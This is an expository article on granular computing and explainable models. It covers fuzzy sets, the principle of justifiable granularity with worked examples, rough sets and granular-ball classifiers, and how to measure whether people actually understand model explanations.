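# Explaining models with information granules, and testing whether people understand the explanations

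## Information granules, interpretable models and what counts as understanding

An information granule is a group of values or cases that a person or program treats as one unit. "Afternoon" is a granule of time, "warm" is a granule of temperature, and a batch of similar patient records can be a granule of data. Granular computing is the study of how to form granules and compute with them. It overlaps with machine learning, in which a program fits a model to examples and then applies it to new cases. A granular model has inputs, rules or outputs made of granules, and engineers can write it out in sentences such as "if the pressure is high and the temperature is low, open the valve". Researchers who build granular models expect people to follow them more easily than a long formula, but only tests with readers can show whether people do.

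### What a granule is

The usual definition of a granule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the engineer who introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. In *From Computing with Numbers to Computing with Words*, Zadeh (1999) calls a granule a clump of physical or mental objects "drawn together by indistinguishability, similarity, proximity or functionality". An earlier version, quoted by Wolff (2021) in *Transparency and granularity in the SP Theory of Intelligence*, gives the example of a human head, whose granules are the forehead, nose, cheeks, ears and eyes. Granules can also contain smaller granules, as years divide into months and months into days.

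Witold Pedrycz, who wrote an early textbook of the field with Andrzej Bargiela, uses much the same wording, but the definition that Wolff takes from him also requires the closeness of the elements to amount to "some useful spatial, temporal, or functional relationship". What is useful depends on the user. Pedrycz and Gomide (2007), in *Fuzzy Systems Engineering*, conclude that no level of granularity suits everyone. Senior managers, for example, think about time in quarters or years, day-to-day operators of a power plant in minutes and hours, and designers of fast circuits in nanoseconds. Pedrycz (2018), in *Granular Computing for Data Analytics*, also insists that granules are formal entities. A loose everyday category becomes an information granule in this sense once someone specifies which values it contains, so that a program can calculate with it.

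Some of the methods used in granular computing are older than its name. Yao (2008), in *Granular Computing*, traces the term "information granulation" to a 1979 paper by Zadeh and "granular computing" to another from 1997, while *GBFRS* (2025) dates the field's start to 1996 and credits both Lin and Zadeh. By then mathematicians had been computing with intervals for about forty years, and rough sets, which bracket a group of cases between a lower and an upper approximation, had existed since the early 1980s. Granular balls, which split a data set into balls of similar cases, came later. Yao, though an enthusiast, judged in 2008 that granular computing was more an attractive idea than a mature theory. The field has since spread into forecasting and classification, but *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) observes that many implementations still treat granules as an isolated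 preprocessing step. The same paper describes a common principle for building a granule, which balances how much of the data it contains (coverage) against how narrow it is (specificity).

### One quantity, granulated in two ways

An interval is the simpler of the two most common kinds of granule. For example, an engineer might call temperatures from 15°C up to 25°C "mild" and those from 25°C up to 35°C "warm". All values inside an interval count as the same, so 25°C and 34°C are equally warm. But 24.9°C is mild and 25°C is warm, though nobody could feel the difference. Pedrycz and Gomide press this point by asking whether 25°C is warm, then whether 24.9°C is, and then 24.95°C, which makes any single boundary look arbitrary.

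A fuzzy set removes the line. Each value belongs to the set to some degree between 0 and 1, which is its membership degree, and a membership function assigns the degrees. For an illustration, let "warm" peak at 30°C and fade to nothing at 20°C and 40°C. Between 20°C and 30°C the membership function is then

μ_warm(t) = (t − 20) / 10.

Let "mild" peak at 20°C and fall to zero at 30°C, so μ_mild(t) = (30 − t) / 10 over the same range. The two schemes treat two sample temperatures as follows.

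| Temperature | Label under intervals | Degree in "mild" | Degree in "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9°C | mild | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 28°C | warm | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A rise from 24.9°C to 25°C changes the interval label but raises the degree of membership in "warm" only from 0.49 to 0.50. These degrees measure how well the word fits a reading and are not probabilities. The second reading, for example, is known to be 28°C, and "warm" fits it to degree 0.80.

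A word attached to an interval or a fuzzy set in this way is a linguistic term, and Zadeh calls a variable that takes such words as its values a linguistic variable. Modifiers change the degree by a formula. The degree of "not warm" is 1 minus the degree of "warm", and the degree of "very warm" is the degree of "warm" squared, so 28°C, which is "warm" to degree 0.80, is "not warm" to degree 0.20 and "very warm" to degree 0.64. Zadeh warns that the squaring rule is a convention and doesn't realistically describe how "very" works in ordinary language. He also points out that "small" can mean different things in different sets of rules. The reader sees only the word, not the formal meaning that the model's designer gave it.

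Terms combine into rules, and rules into a model. In one of Zadeh's examples, three rules describe a curve: if X is small then Y is small, if X is medium then Y is large, and if X is large then Y is small. Each rule covers one patch of the graph, and together the patches trace a curve that rises and then falls. Readers can learn the curve's shape from the rules, but not its height at X = 4 unless they also know where "small" shades into "medium".

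### Why granules might help people

The argument for granules is based on a view of how people think. In *Information Granulation and its Centrality in Human and Machine Intelligence*, Zadeh (1998) argues that granulation often reflects the limits of human ability to resolve detail and store information. In a paper the following year, he calls it a form of data compression and notes that people park cars, drive through heavy traffic and summarise stories without measuring anything. Pedrycz and Gomide similarly observe that someone looking at a photograph sees trees and a lake rather than single pixels, and that a cardiologist reads a heart trace by its segments. They write that people resist explicit numbers and work at a higher level of abstraction, so a computer that has to deal with people should work at that level too. In *Interpretability and Explainability in Data Analytics*, Pedrycz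 (2020) applies this idea to explainable artificial intelligence, the effort to make the outputs of learned models intelligible. He says two things make a model interpretable, a suitable level of abstraction and a logical structure, and proposes information granules as a convenient way to get both.

This is a hypothesis. Its supporters offer good everyday examples of how people perceive and act, but these do not show that a person who reads "high" in a model's rule will work out what the model does. For that, the reader's "high" has to cover roughly the same values as the model's, and it may not. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, describe a doctor who is sure that high blood pressure matters for the heart but much less sure which number counts as high. The doctor would agree with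 a rule about high blood pressure and could still misjudge which patients it picks out.

Fuzzy sets had fierce critics from the start, but their objections were mostly not about whether fuzzy rules help the people who read them. In attacks that Zadeh himself reprints, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman wondered in 1972 whether the linguistic variable was an important idea or wishful thinking, and the computer scientist William Kahan said in 1975 that he could think of no problem that ordinary logic would not solve better. Both were asking whether fuzzy methods were good science and engineering, and even a complete answer would not settle whether readers benefit from the rules.

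### Models that people can read and explanations added afterwards

One way to make a model intelligible is to build it in a form that people can read directly. The other is to train whatever predicts best and add an explanation later. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call the first kind of model a glass box, and give decision trees and logical rules as examples. Their examples of black boxes include random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, and the neural networks that classify images. They side with researchers who think glass boxes can be both readable and accurate, and who dispute the common belief that black boxes predict better.

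When a model is readable, the part that produced a decision can serve as the explanation. An added explanation is separate from the model and can describe it wrongly. Granules can be used in both approaches, since an engineer can build a model from fuzzy rules or use granules to describe a neural network that contains no granules.

A model can be readable in form and still be easy to misinterpret. Kovalerchuk and colleagues argue that this happens with linear models, which add up weighted inputs, when the inputs have different units. These models have a reputation for being easy to interpret because each weight seems to show how much its input matters. But if a model scores objects as 2 × length in decimetres + 5 × weight in kilograms, weight looks more important. With length in metres, the same model becomes 20 × length + 5 × weight, and length looks more important, although every object's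 score is unchanged. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call an explanation based on such weights a quasi-explanation because it rests on terms that mean nothing in the field where people use the model, in this case the weighted sum of a length and a weight.

To fix this, they replace the sloping line that separates the two classes with a staircase. Each step becomes a rule with one interval for length and one for weight, and the user sees only the rule that applies to the object being classified. In effect, they explain a linear model with granules. The rule is in real units and easy to read, but the staircase only approximates the line, so the rule and the model can disagree about objects close to it.

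A model's size can also make it hard to understand. Kovalerchuk and colleagues imagine a decision tree with hundreds of nodes, in which one branch tests fifty conditions such as x₁ > 5 and x₂ < 6. A person can check any single condition but still not grasp the whole branch. They suggest coarser wording. If x₁ and x₃ are the width and length of an object and x₂ is its weight, the branch might shrink to "large, light objects belong to class 1", or even to "objects like buckets". This wording is far easier to remember, but it omits the thresholds needed to classify borderline cases.

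A reader can understand and apply a rule without knowing why it should hold. Kovalerchuk and colleagues therefore distinguish an explainable model, which a domain expert can understand and apply, from an explained one, which the expert also accepts because it agrees with domain knowledge from outside the data set. They compare this to Kepler, who had an accurate rule for the planets before physicists had a theory that explained it.

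### Accuracy, correctness and understanding

Claims about interpretable models often conflate three quantities that need to be measured separately. Suppose an electricity company trains a large decision tree to forecast which transformers will fail within a year, and the forecast is right for 96% of transformers not used in training. That percentage is the model's accuracy, which measures how often its forecasts match what happens.

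For each forecast, the software prints the branch that the tree followed, with all fifty conditions in order and their exact thresholds. The printout contains everything that drove the forecast and nothing else, so its correctness, meaning how closely the explanation matches the model, is as high as it can be. Correctness is also called faithfulness or fidelity, and Kovalerchuk and colleagues use "soundness" for an explanation that matches how the model works.

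An engineer now studies ten of these printouts and puts them away. She then gets the data on 100 new transformers, half of which the tree forecasts will fail, and has to predict the tree's forecast for each. She is right 53 times, about as often as she would be by guessing. Although the model is accurate and the explanation is faithful, she has learned almost nothing about what the tree will forecast.

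Each quantity can change without the others. Suppose the company replaces the printout with the sentence "old transformers that run hot tend to fail", and the engineer's score rises to 75. Her understanding has improved, but the explanation is less correct because it omits most of what the tree tests. If the company instead trained a tree with only two conditions, using bad records, its forecasts would often be wrong, but she could predict every one of them after studying the tree for a minute. A short explanation worded in granules also doesn't guarantee that she will understand the tree. If "hot" in the tree starts at 90°C and she thinks it starts at 70°C, she will make mistakes about the transformers in between, however faithful the sentence is.

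Kovalerchuk and colleagues take a formal definition of understanding in this sense from Muggleton and colleagues (2018). The comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S, P), is the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new material after studying P briefly and without looking at it again. The inspection time, T(S, P), is the average time they spend studying P first. Both measures depend on the population as well as the program, so a result from engineers may not hold for patients. A third measure, textual complexity, counts the symbols in P. It is convenient because it can be computed without recruiting readers, but it doesn't measure how well anyone understands P.

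The definitions go back to criteria that Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed in 1988. A program meets his weak criterion if it predicts better as it gets more data, and his strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbols. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied the training data alone. A granular model with legible rules meets the strong criterion by construction, but only an experiment can show whether it meets the ultra-strong one.

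The engineer's test scored how well she predicted the tree, including its mistakes, whereas Michie's scores how well the learner does the task itself. The two scores will usually be close when the model is accurate, but they differ where it errs. Being able to predict the model is most useful in those cases, because someone who can foresee a wrong forecast can refuse to act on it.

Demonstrated understanding is what a person can do in a scored task such as the engineer's, while perceived understanding is how well the person says they understand. The two need separate measurements, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) includes both. It scores how often participants correctly predict an AI's classifications, a task called forward simulation, and then asks them in a survey to rate their own understanding.

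## Constructing a single granule from data

An expert can set the bounds of a granule such as "warm" by hand, or a program can compute them from data. A well-established rule for computing them is the principle of justifiable granularity, which balances coverage against specificity. The builder scores each candidate granule on both and picks the one with the highest product of the two scores. *The Principle of Justifiable Granularity and an Optimization of Information Granularity Allocation* (Pedrycz, 2011) presented the principle as one of two central concepts of granular computing, and Pedrycz and Homenda developed it at length in 2013.

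### Coverage times specificity

Take N numbers x₁, …, x_N and a candidate interval [a, b]. Its coverage is the share of the numbers that fall inside it:

cov = (number of x_k with a ≤ x_k ≤ b) / N.

Its specificity is a score that falls as the interval gets longer. Pedrycz (2022), in *Granular Relational Calculus*, uses a straight line:

sp = 1 − (b − a) / range,

where the range is the largest value in the data minus the smallest. A single point has specificity 1, and an interval as wide as the data has specificity 0. The program then looks for the a and b that maximise cov × sp.

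Suppose ten patients at a clinic waited 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 15 minutes, a range of 14 minutes. Only intervals that begin and end on a data point need checking, because trimming empty space from either end of an interval shortens it without losing any data. That leaves 28 candidates, including the following.

| Interval | Values inside | Coverage | Specificity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
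| [1, 15] | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 7] | 9 | 0.9 | 0.571 | 0.514 |
| [3, 7] | 8 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.571 |
| [4, 7] | 7 | 0.7 | 0.786 | 0.550 |
| [4, 6] | 6 | 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.514 |
| [5, 5] | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 |

The winner is [3, 7], which leaves out the shortest wait and the longest.

*Measures of Specificity Used in the Principle of Justifiable Granularity*, by Kosheleva and Kreinovich, uses decision theory to derive why coverage and specificity should be multiplied, rather than added or reduced to the smaller of the two. Let P be the share of points that a granule of a given size covers, u the value to the user of having a point represented by a granule of that size, and u₀ the value of having the point dropped. The expected value is P·u + (1 − P)·u₀ = P·(u − u₀) + u₀. The last term is the same for every granule, so the best granule maximises P·(u − u₀), where P is the coverage and u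 − u₀ corresponds to specificity. On this account, specificity measures how much better it is to summarise a point with this granule than to drop it, which depends on what the user wants the summary for.

### Building outward from the median, and fuzzy granules

A second version fixes a centre first and then finds each bound separately. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregation of Classifiers*, use it to combine the outputs of ten or fifteen classifiers. For each class, the data are the probabilities that the classifiers assign to it, and the granule is an interval around their median. The upper bound b is the data point that maximises

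V(b) = (number of x_k from the median up to b) × exp(−c·(b − median)),

and the lower bound comes from the mirror image of the same formula. The constant c, which Nguyen and colleagues write as α, sets how heavily length counts against the interval.

The median of the ten waiting times is 5. With c = 0.1, the candidates 5, 6, 7 and 15 for the upper bound score 2.00, 3.62, 4.09 and 2.21, so the upper bound is 7, which has the highest score. The candidates 5, 4, 3 and 1 for the lower bound score 2.00, 3.62, 4.09 and 4.02, so the lower bound is 3 and the interval is again [3, 7]. The interval shrinks to [4, 6] with c = 0.3 and to the single value 5 with c = 1.

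Fixing the centre can change the result. Pedrycz drew 500 numbers from a normal distribution centred on 0. When he optimised both bounds together, he got [−0.896, 1.261], which is lopsided although the distribution is symmetric. Starting from the mean gave [−0.983, 0.846]. He points out that the joint search is more flexible and can reach a higher product, but it can also fit chance features of the sample.

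For a fuzzy set A, a value counts towards coverage only to the degree that it belongs, so coverage is the average membership degree, (1/N) × Σ A(x_k). Specificity needs a length, and a fuzzy set has no single one. The usual solution is to slice it. The α-cut A_α is the set of values whose membership is at least α, which for a triangular set is an ordinary interval that gets shorter as α rises. The specificity of the fuzzy set is the average specificity of its slices:

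sp(A) = ∫₀¹ sp(A_α) dα.

A triangular granule over the waiting times might peak at 5 minutes and fall to zero at 2 and 8. The membership degrees add up to 5.33, so coverage is 0.533. The slice at height α has length 6(1 − α), which averages 3, so specificity is 1 − 3/14 = 0.786. The product of coverage and specificity is 0.419. Widening the triangle until it reaches zero at about 0.7 and 9.3 raises the product to 0.430, the maximum for a symmetric triangle centred on 5 with these data.

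In several dimensions, one can use the same rule to grow a radius around a central point. Jia, Zhang and Pedrycz (2024) build granular balls in a similar way in *Generation of Granular-Balls for Clustering Based on the Principle of Justifiable Granularity*.

### Justified relative to what?

If the patient who waited 15 minutes had waited 8 instead, the coverage of [3, 7] and [4, 6] would stay at 0.8 and 0.6, because neither interval contains 15 or 8. But the range would fall from 14 to 7, so each interval would take up twice as large a share of it. The product for [3, 7] would drop to 0.8 × 0.429 = 0.343, and [4, 6] would now have the higher product, 0.6 × 0.714 = 0.429.

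This result is odd because the granule narrowed even though the least typical patient became more typical. It happens because the range depends on the extremes. If the builder fixes the range at 14 in advance, the same change makes [3, 8] the best interval, with a product of 0.579. The median version with c = 0.1 also gives [3, 8]. Both intervals now include the value that moved closer.

An outlier can fall outside a granule and still affect its width, so Livi and Sadeghian (2015) are only partly right when they write, in *Data granulation by the principles of uncertainty*, that a procedure built on the principle forms its granule without considering outliers. If the longest wait had been 30 minutes, for example, [1, 7] would have had the highest score, 0.714. The effect is larger in Pedrycz's own examples. With 500 draws from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values,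 the joint search gave [−10.123, 14.808], which is more than eleven times as long as the interval for the normal distribution.

The choice of specificity score matters as much as the data. If we square the specificity for the original ten values, so that length counts for more, [3, 7] scores 0.8 × 0.510 = 0.408 and [4, 6] wins with 0.6 × 0.735 = 0.441. Kosheleva and Kreinovich report that, of the scores researchers had tried, exponential ones and powers of a linear score, such as the square, worked best. They derive both forms from assumptions about symmetry, such as that adding the same unsuspected measurement error to every granule should not change which one is preferred. Their derivation does not fix the constants, including the exponent, which decides the winner in this example.

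Whether a granule is justified therefore depends on the size measure and the weighting. The builder can check how much this matters by repeating the calculation with specificity raised to different powers. The results for the original waiting times are as follows.

| Power of specificity | Best interval |
|---|---|
| above 0 and below 0.53 | [1, 7] |
| 0.53 to 1.40 | [3, 7] |
| 1.40 to 1.77 | [3, 6] and [4, 7], tied |
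| 1.77 to 5.07 | [4, 6] |

The usual power of 1 lies well inside its band, so a small change in the weighting doesn't change the interval, but doubling the power does. A builder should also remove the largest and smallest values in turn, try a range based on knowledge of the field, and resample the data to see how far the bounds move. If they move a lot, publishing [3, 7] as *the* typical wait without stating the weighting would be misleading.

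These checks test a granule's stability but not its quality. Livi and Sadeghian observe that the principle has no built-in measure of quality, so people have to judge a granule indirectly, by interpreting it, computing some other index or seeing how well a larger system works with it. They propose comparing the uncertainty in the granule with the uncertainty in the data, though they don't offer this as a replacement. Nguyen and colleagues rely on the larger system's performance and choose c by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the training data to test each setting. This gives them a principled value of c for classification, but that value may not suit someone who has to read the interval.

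### Using granules where measurements are missing

In *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks*, Chuyi Dai, Pedrycz and four colleagues use granules as part of a larger system. They consider an engineer who has accurate measurements from a small part of a machine's operating range and only rough knowledge of the rest. A knowledge landmark expresses a piece of that rough knowledge as a pair of granules, one for inputs and one for outputs, and can be read as "if x is A, then y is B".

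Dai's group builds the landmarks from earlier cases. First, they cover the outputs with overlapping bell-shaped fuzzy sets, which are narrower where the data are dense. Next, for each fuzzy set, a clustering algorithm finds groups of inputs that tend to produce outputs in that set, weighting each case by the degree to which its output belongs to the set. Finally, they choose the width of the input granule along each axis that maximises coverage times specificity.

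A small neural network then learns from the measurements and the landmarks together by minimising

L = λ·L_data + (1 − λ)·L_knowledge.

L_data is the squared error on the measurements. To compute L_knowledge, the program takes 20,000 inputs without known outputs from across the whole operating range and adds up, for each input x and each landmark (A, B),

A(x) × (1 − B(ŷ) × sp(B))²,

where ŷ is the network's prediction at x, and then averages over the inputs. The penalty is large when x clearly belongs to A but the prediction lies outside B. A narrow B pulls the prediction towards its centre more strongly than a wide one. If several landmarks apply and roughly agree, the prediction that minimises the penalty is a weighted average of their centres.

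The group tested this on two simulations. In one, the network uses position and time to predict the concentration of a pollutant after two spills, with 40 landmarks. In the other, it uses a piston's weight and surface area to predict its cycle time, with 25 landmarks. For each simulation, they trained on four different small windows of measurements and tested over the full range. The table gives the typical size of the error (root mean squared error, averaged over ten runs).

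| Simulation and window | Measurements only | With landmarks | Average reduction per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill, 1 | 7.675 | 7.258 | 5.5% |
| Spill, 2 | 7.300 | 6.834 | 6.5% |
| Spill, 3 | 8.285 | 6.086 | 24.9% |
| Spill, 4 | 7.797 | 7.505 | 3.8% |
| Piston, 1 | 0.194 | 0.111 | 37.9% |
| Piston, 2 | 0.198 | 0.114 | 38.3% |
| Piston, 3 | 0.167 | 0.112 | 31.7% |
| Piston, 4 | 0.247 | 0.121 | 48.0% |

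The landmarks helped in all eight windows, but the percentages make the spill results look stronger than they are. Always predicting the average concentration gives an error of 7.061. The network without landmarks had a higher error than that in every spill window, and the network with landmarks still did in windows 1 and 4. The piston results are much stronger. The landmarks closed 69% to 79% of the gap between the network and a simulator that had the exact physical parameters behind the local measurements.

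To test how much of the gain comes from the principle of justifiable granularity, Dai's group removed both the specificity factor in the penalty and the widths derived from the principle in one window of each simulation. The simplified landmarks kept 93.0% of the gain on the spill and 84.3% on the piston. Most of the benefit therefore comes from rough knowledge of the whole range, and sizing the granules carefully adds a modest improvement.

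When the group shifted or deleted landmarks at random, the network still beat the one trained on measurements alone in 35 of 36 conditions. Deleting each landmark with a probability of one half raised the error by an average of 13.68%. Moving the centres of the output granules raised it more, by up to 19.36%. This robustness matters because real experts are often slightly wrong, but the experiments involved no experts. Every landmark came from simulated cases spread over the full range (20,000 for the spill), so the "knowledge" was an imprecise copy of the system that generated the test data. Errors in an engineer's recollections may be less random.

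The errors in the table also depend on a λ chosen using correct outputs from the full range, which an engineer in this position wouldn't have. A rule that doesn't use these outputs kept between 82.7% and 98.0% of the improvement across the eight windows. Ordinary cross-validation on the local measurements fails here. On the piston, the landmarks help little inside the window where the measurements are, so cross-validation set λ to 1, which switches the landmarks off.

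### Does a narrow granule mean more?

Advocates of the principle claim that specificity makes a granule more meaningful, as well as improving predictions. Pedrycz associates coverage with evidence and specificity with semantics, and he expects a granule with well-defined semantics to be easy to interpret and to distinguish from others. Nguyen and colleagues call the specificity requirement "sound semantics" and treat a more compact granule as better.

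"Between 2 and 4" carries more information than "between 0 and 10" because it rules out more possibilities. But the length of an interval doesn't show whether a reader knows what the granule means. Suppose the clinic puts up a sign that promises a "typical" wait, and a patient takes this to cover about nine people in ten. The interval [3, 7] covers eight of the ten recorded waits and [4, 6] covers only six, so the narrower granule is further from what she understands by "typical". The most specific granule is a single value, and hardly anyone would say that only a wait of exactly five minutes is typical.

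Specificity doesn't make granules distinguishable either. The intervals [4, 6] and [4.1, 6.1] are equally narrow and almost identical, so labelling one "normal" and the other "long" would confuse readers. The formula can't prevent this because it scores one granule at a time. Semantic cointension, the agreement between a label's formal meaning and the meaning a reader gives it, has to be checked separately.

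Dai's group also set the landmarks from the data alone, spacing the centres of the output granules evenly between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated outputs. One could label the five granules for the spill from "very low" to "very high", but nobody asked a safety officer what concentration she would call high.

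## Dividing labelled data into granules: rough sets and granular balls

The waiting times in the previous section had no labels. In a classification problem, each training case also has a label, which is the known answer, such as flu or no flu. The granules then have to separate cases with different labels as well as group similar cases. Rough sets group cases whose records are identical, while granular balls group cases that lie close together, so they also work when no two records are the same.

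### Patients with identical records

Suppose a clinic notes whether six patients have a fever and a cough, and later learns who had flu.

| Patients | Fever | Cough | Flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | yes | both |
| 3 and 4 | yes | no | patient 3 only |
| 5 and 6 | no | no | neither |

In rough set theory, which the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced, patients with the same value on every recorded feature form one granule. That gives three granules of two patients each. No combination of whole granules contains exactly the three flu patients, because patients 3 and 4 share a granule and only patient 3 had flu. Pawlak therefore brackets the flu patients between two sets:

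- The lower approximation combines the granules in which everyone had flu. It contains two patients, 1 and 2.
- The upper approximation combines the granules in which at least one patient had flu. It contains four patients, 1 to 4.

The boundary is the difference between the upper and lower approximations, and here it contains patients 3 and 4. A new patient with a fever and a cough matches the lower approximation, so the answer is "flu". A patient with neither symptom falls outside the upper approximation, so the answer is "not flu". A patient with a fever but no cough matches the boundary, where the records support neither answer, so the clinic can reply "undecided" and order a test. Yao developed this idea into a general theory called three-way decision, in which a system accepts, rejects or defers.

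The boundary depends on which features the clinic records. If it stopped recording coughs, patients 1 to 4 would form a single granule, the lower approximation would be empty, and all four would be undecided. Adding more patients described by the same two features can't shrink the boundary, but adding a new feature might.

Exact matching breaks down with measurements. If the clinic recorded temperatures to a tenth of a degree, most patients would have a granule to themselves, and the boundary would vanish only because nobody matched anybody else. Fuzzy rough sets replace identity with similarity. Palangetić, Cornelis and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-class granular approximation by means of disjoint and adjacent fuzzy granules*, use a formula that, for one feature, gives

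similarity(u, v) = max(1 − γ·|u − v| / range, 0),

where γ sets how quickly similarity fades. With their preferred fuzzy logic, the degree to which a flu patient belongs to the lower approximation is 1 minus the similarity to the most similar patient without flu. With γ = 3 and a range of 4°C, temperatures of 39.0°C and 38.5°C have a similarity of 0.625. If the hotter patient had flu and the other, her closest match without flu, did not, she belongs to the lower approximation only to degree 0.375. Palangetić and colleagues also describe a way to remove contradictions by changing the degrees of class membership as little as possible. Patients 3 and 4, whose records are identical, would each get a degree of 0.5 for flu if squared error measures the change.

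### Splitting balls until they are pure

Granular balls start from distance. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Granular-Ball Computing*, describe the basic procedure for classification, which works from coarse to fine:

1. Put all the training cases in one ball.
2. Compute the ball's centre (the mean of its cases), its radius, its label (the most common class inside) and its purity (the share of its cases in that class).
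3. If the purity is below a threshold, split the ball in two and return to step 2 for each part.
4. Otherwise, keep the ball.

Many programs split a ball using 2-means clustering, which places two centres, assigns each case to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. A ball's radius is either the average or the largest distance from its cases to its centre. Xia and colleagues say the average gives clearer boundaries, but it leaves some cases outside the ball they belong to.

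Take 20 points, 14 in class A and 6 in class B, and a threshold of 0.9.

| Ball | Points | In class A | Label | Purity | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 20 | 14 | A | 0.70 | split |
| First part | 12 | 12 | A | 1.00 | keep |
| Second part | 8 | 2 | B | 0.75 | split again |

If the two A points in the second part lie close together, the next split can separate them from the six B points, leaving three pure balls. With a threshold of 0.75, the program would have stopped at two balls and treated those two A points as B. With a threshold of 0.70, it would have kept the original ball and labelled everything A.

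A classifier can give a new case the label of the nearest ball, or another learning method can use the balls as a smaller training set. In *GBFRVFL*, Quadir, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) train a neural network with random hidden weights on ball centres instead of individual cases. On 37 data sets, the ordinary network averaged 81.55% accuracy and an earlier version trained on balls averaged 79.62%, so compression alone reduced accuracy. Their best version, which also weights each ball by how reliable it appears, reached 84.46%.

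### Balls that leave some cases undecided

The two stray A points might have the wrong labels. If so, a program that requires purity 1 will still isolate them, and the resulting balls will give new cases nearby the same wrong label. Yang, Xiaodiao and colleagues try to prevent this in *A robust three-way classifier with shadowed granular-balls based on justifiable granularity* (2024) by replacing the purity threshold with a trade-off between coverage and specificity. They measure both as entropies. Coverage entropy rises as the program makes more balls, and specificity entropy falls as the labels inside the balls become less mixed. The program keeps splitting until every ball is pure, then returns to the stage at which a weighted sum of the two entropies was lowest.

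The builder still chooses the weight, θ, which replaces the purity threshold and can also change the result abruptly. For the 20 points, any θ below about 0.77 gives the three pure balls, and any higher θ gives the single ball covering everything. The two-ball stage never has the lowest score.

Yang and colleagues then divide the space around each ball into zones. A case at distance d from the centre of a ball with average radius r belongs to the ball to degree exp(−d²/2r²). The program picks a cut-off α and treats degrees of at least 1 − α as the core and degrees of α or less as outside. If α is 0.3, for example, the core extends to 0.84 times the radius and an intermediate zone to 1.55 times. The classifier gives a new case one of these answers:

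- If the case lies in the core of one or more balls with the same label, it gets that label. If those balls have different labels, it is undecided.
- If it lies in no core but in at least one intermediate zone, the program adds up its degrees for each label. A label with more than half the total wins, and otherwise the case is undecided.
- If it lies outside every ball, it is undecided.

With two classes, one label always has more than half the total unless there is an exact tie. All 12 data sets in the experiments have two classes, so almost every undecided case must have been in overlapping cores or far from all the balls. Cases far from the training data are doubtful for a different reason than those in the flu example, where identical patients had different outcomes. A doctor who receives an undecided case would want to know which reason applies.

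To test robustness to wrong labels, Yang's group flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels. On an image data set with 30% flipped, their classifier had an accuracy of 0.830, against 0.781 for GBG++, another granular-ball method. When it assigned a case to the target class, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 38% for GBG++. But it found only 42% of the cases in that class, while GBG++ found 78%. Its advantage was also less consistent at low noise. With 10% of labels flipped, GBG++ was more accurate on several data sets, including one of genuine and forged banknotes (0.977 against 0.937).

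### Letting the shortest description choose

Two 2026 papers from one research group replace the purity threshold with the minimum description length principle. This principle favours the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the description of the model itself. *A Boundary-Aware Non-parametric Granular-Ball Classifier Based on Minimum Description Length* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with classification, and *MDL-GBG* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with clustering unlabelled data. Both programs compare three options for each ball.

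| Option | In classification | In clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | one ball | one ball |
| Split | two balls | two balls |
| Partly refine | a core ball, and a ball of the points nearest to other classes | a core ball, and outlying points that the program tries to place later |

The clustering version is easier to work through by hand. With a single feature, the description length of a ball containing m points with variance σ² is

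L = (m/2)(1 + ln 2πσ²) + ln m.

The first term falls as the points get closer together, and the second is the cost of specifying the ball. Splitting adds a cost for recording which point goes where, which is m·ln 2 for two equal halves. Suppose a ball holds two groups of ten points, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the groups are centred on 0.2 and 0.8, one ball costs 7.6 and two balls cost −13.1, so splitting is better than keeping the ball whole. If they are centred on 0.42 and 0.58, two balls still cost −13.1 but one ball costs only −15.8, so keeping it whole is better. (Lengths can be negative because the formula omits a constant that is the same for every option.)

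In the classification version, the program builds balls for one class at a time, so every ball is pure from the start. A ball may still lie too close to another class, so the program assigns each point a risk of 1/(1 + (δ/r)²), where δ is the point's distance to the nearest point of another class and r is the ball's radius. The risk is 0.5 when δ equals r and 0.2 when δ is twice r. A high average risk lengthens the description, so it can be worthwhile to separate the exposed edge of a ball from its core.

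Xian and colleagues tested the classifier on 18 data sets against seven other methods. It had the best average rank and the best average accuracy, 0.9309, ahead of a support vector machine (0.9291) and XGBoost (0.9255), which combines many decision trees. But it was best or joint best in accuracy on only five data sets, and its lead in average accuracy depends on Lenses, a data set with 24 cases. Without Lenses, the support vector machine is ahead, 0.935 to 0.933. XGBoost also overtakes the new classifier on macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight.

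The classification paper reports no significance test, but the clustering paper does. For eight methods on 18 data sets, it gives 2.47 as the smallest significant difference in average rank. The classification comparison also covers eight methods and 18 data sets. The new classifier's average rank for accuracy is 2.69, compared with 3.00 for XGBoost and 3.03 for the support vector machine. By that standard, it clearly beats two older ball methods and a single decision tree, but not the other four methods. It is also slow, taking an average of 2,546 seconds on data sets with more than 10,000 cases, while XGBoost took less than half a second.

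Clustering gave similar results. With agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, grouping the balls matched the true classes better than grouping individual points on 16 of 18 data sets. This combination had the best average rank of the eight methods, but its lead over three of the four rival ball methods was not significant. The method has a fixed setting, β, for the size of the region around a core, although Xian and colleagues call it non-parametric. Raising β from 2 to 2.25 cut the average agreement score on seven data sets from 0.609 to 0.534.

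### What "interpretable" refers to

These papers use "interpretable" for several properties. Xia and colleagues apply it to the structure of the model, in which balls summarise regions of the data and form a hierarchy from coarse to fine. They compare this to the way human vision takes in a whole scene before its details. Yang and colleagues say purity has "strong interpretability" as a rule for when to stop splitting. Palangetić and colleagues describe a granule as a collection of cases "that can be interpreted jointly", in their setting because related cases lead to the same or a related decision.

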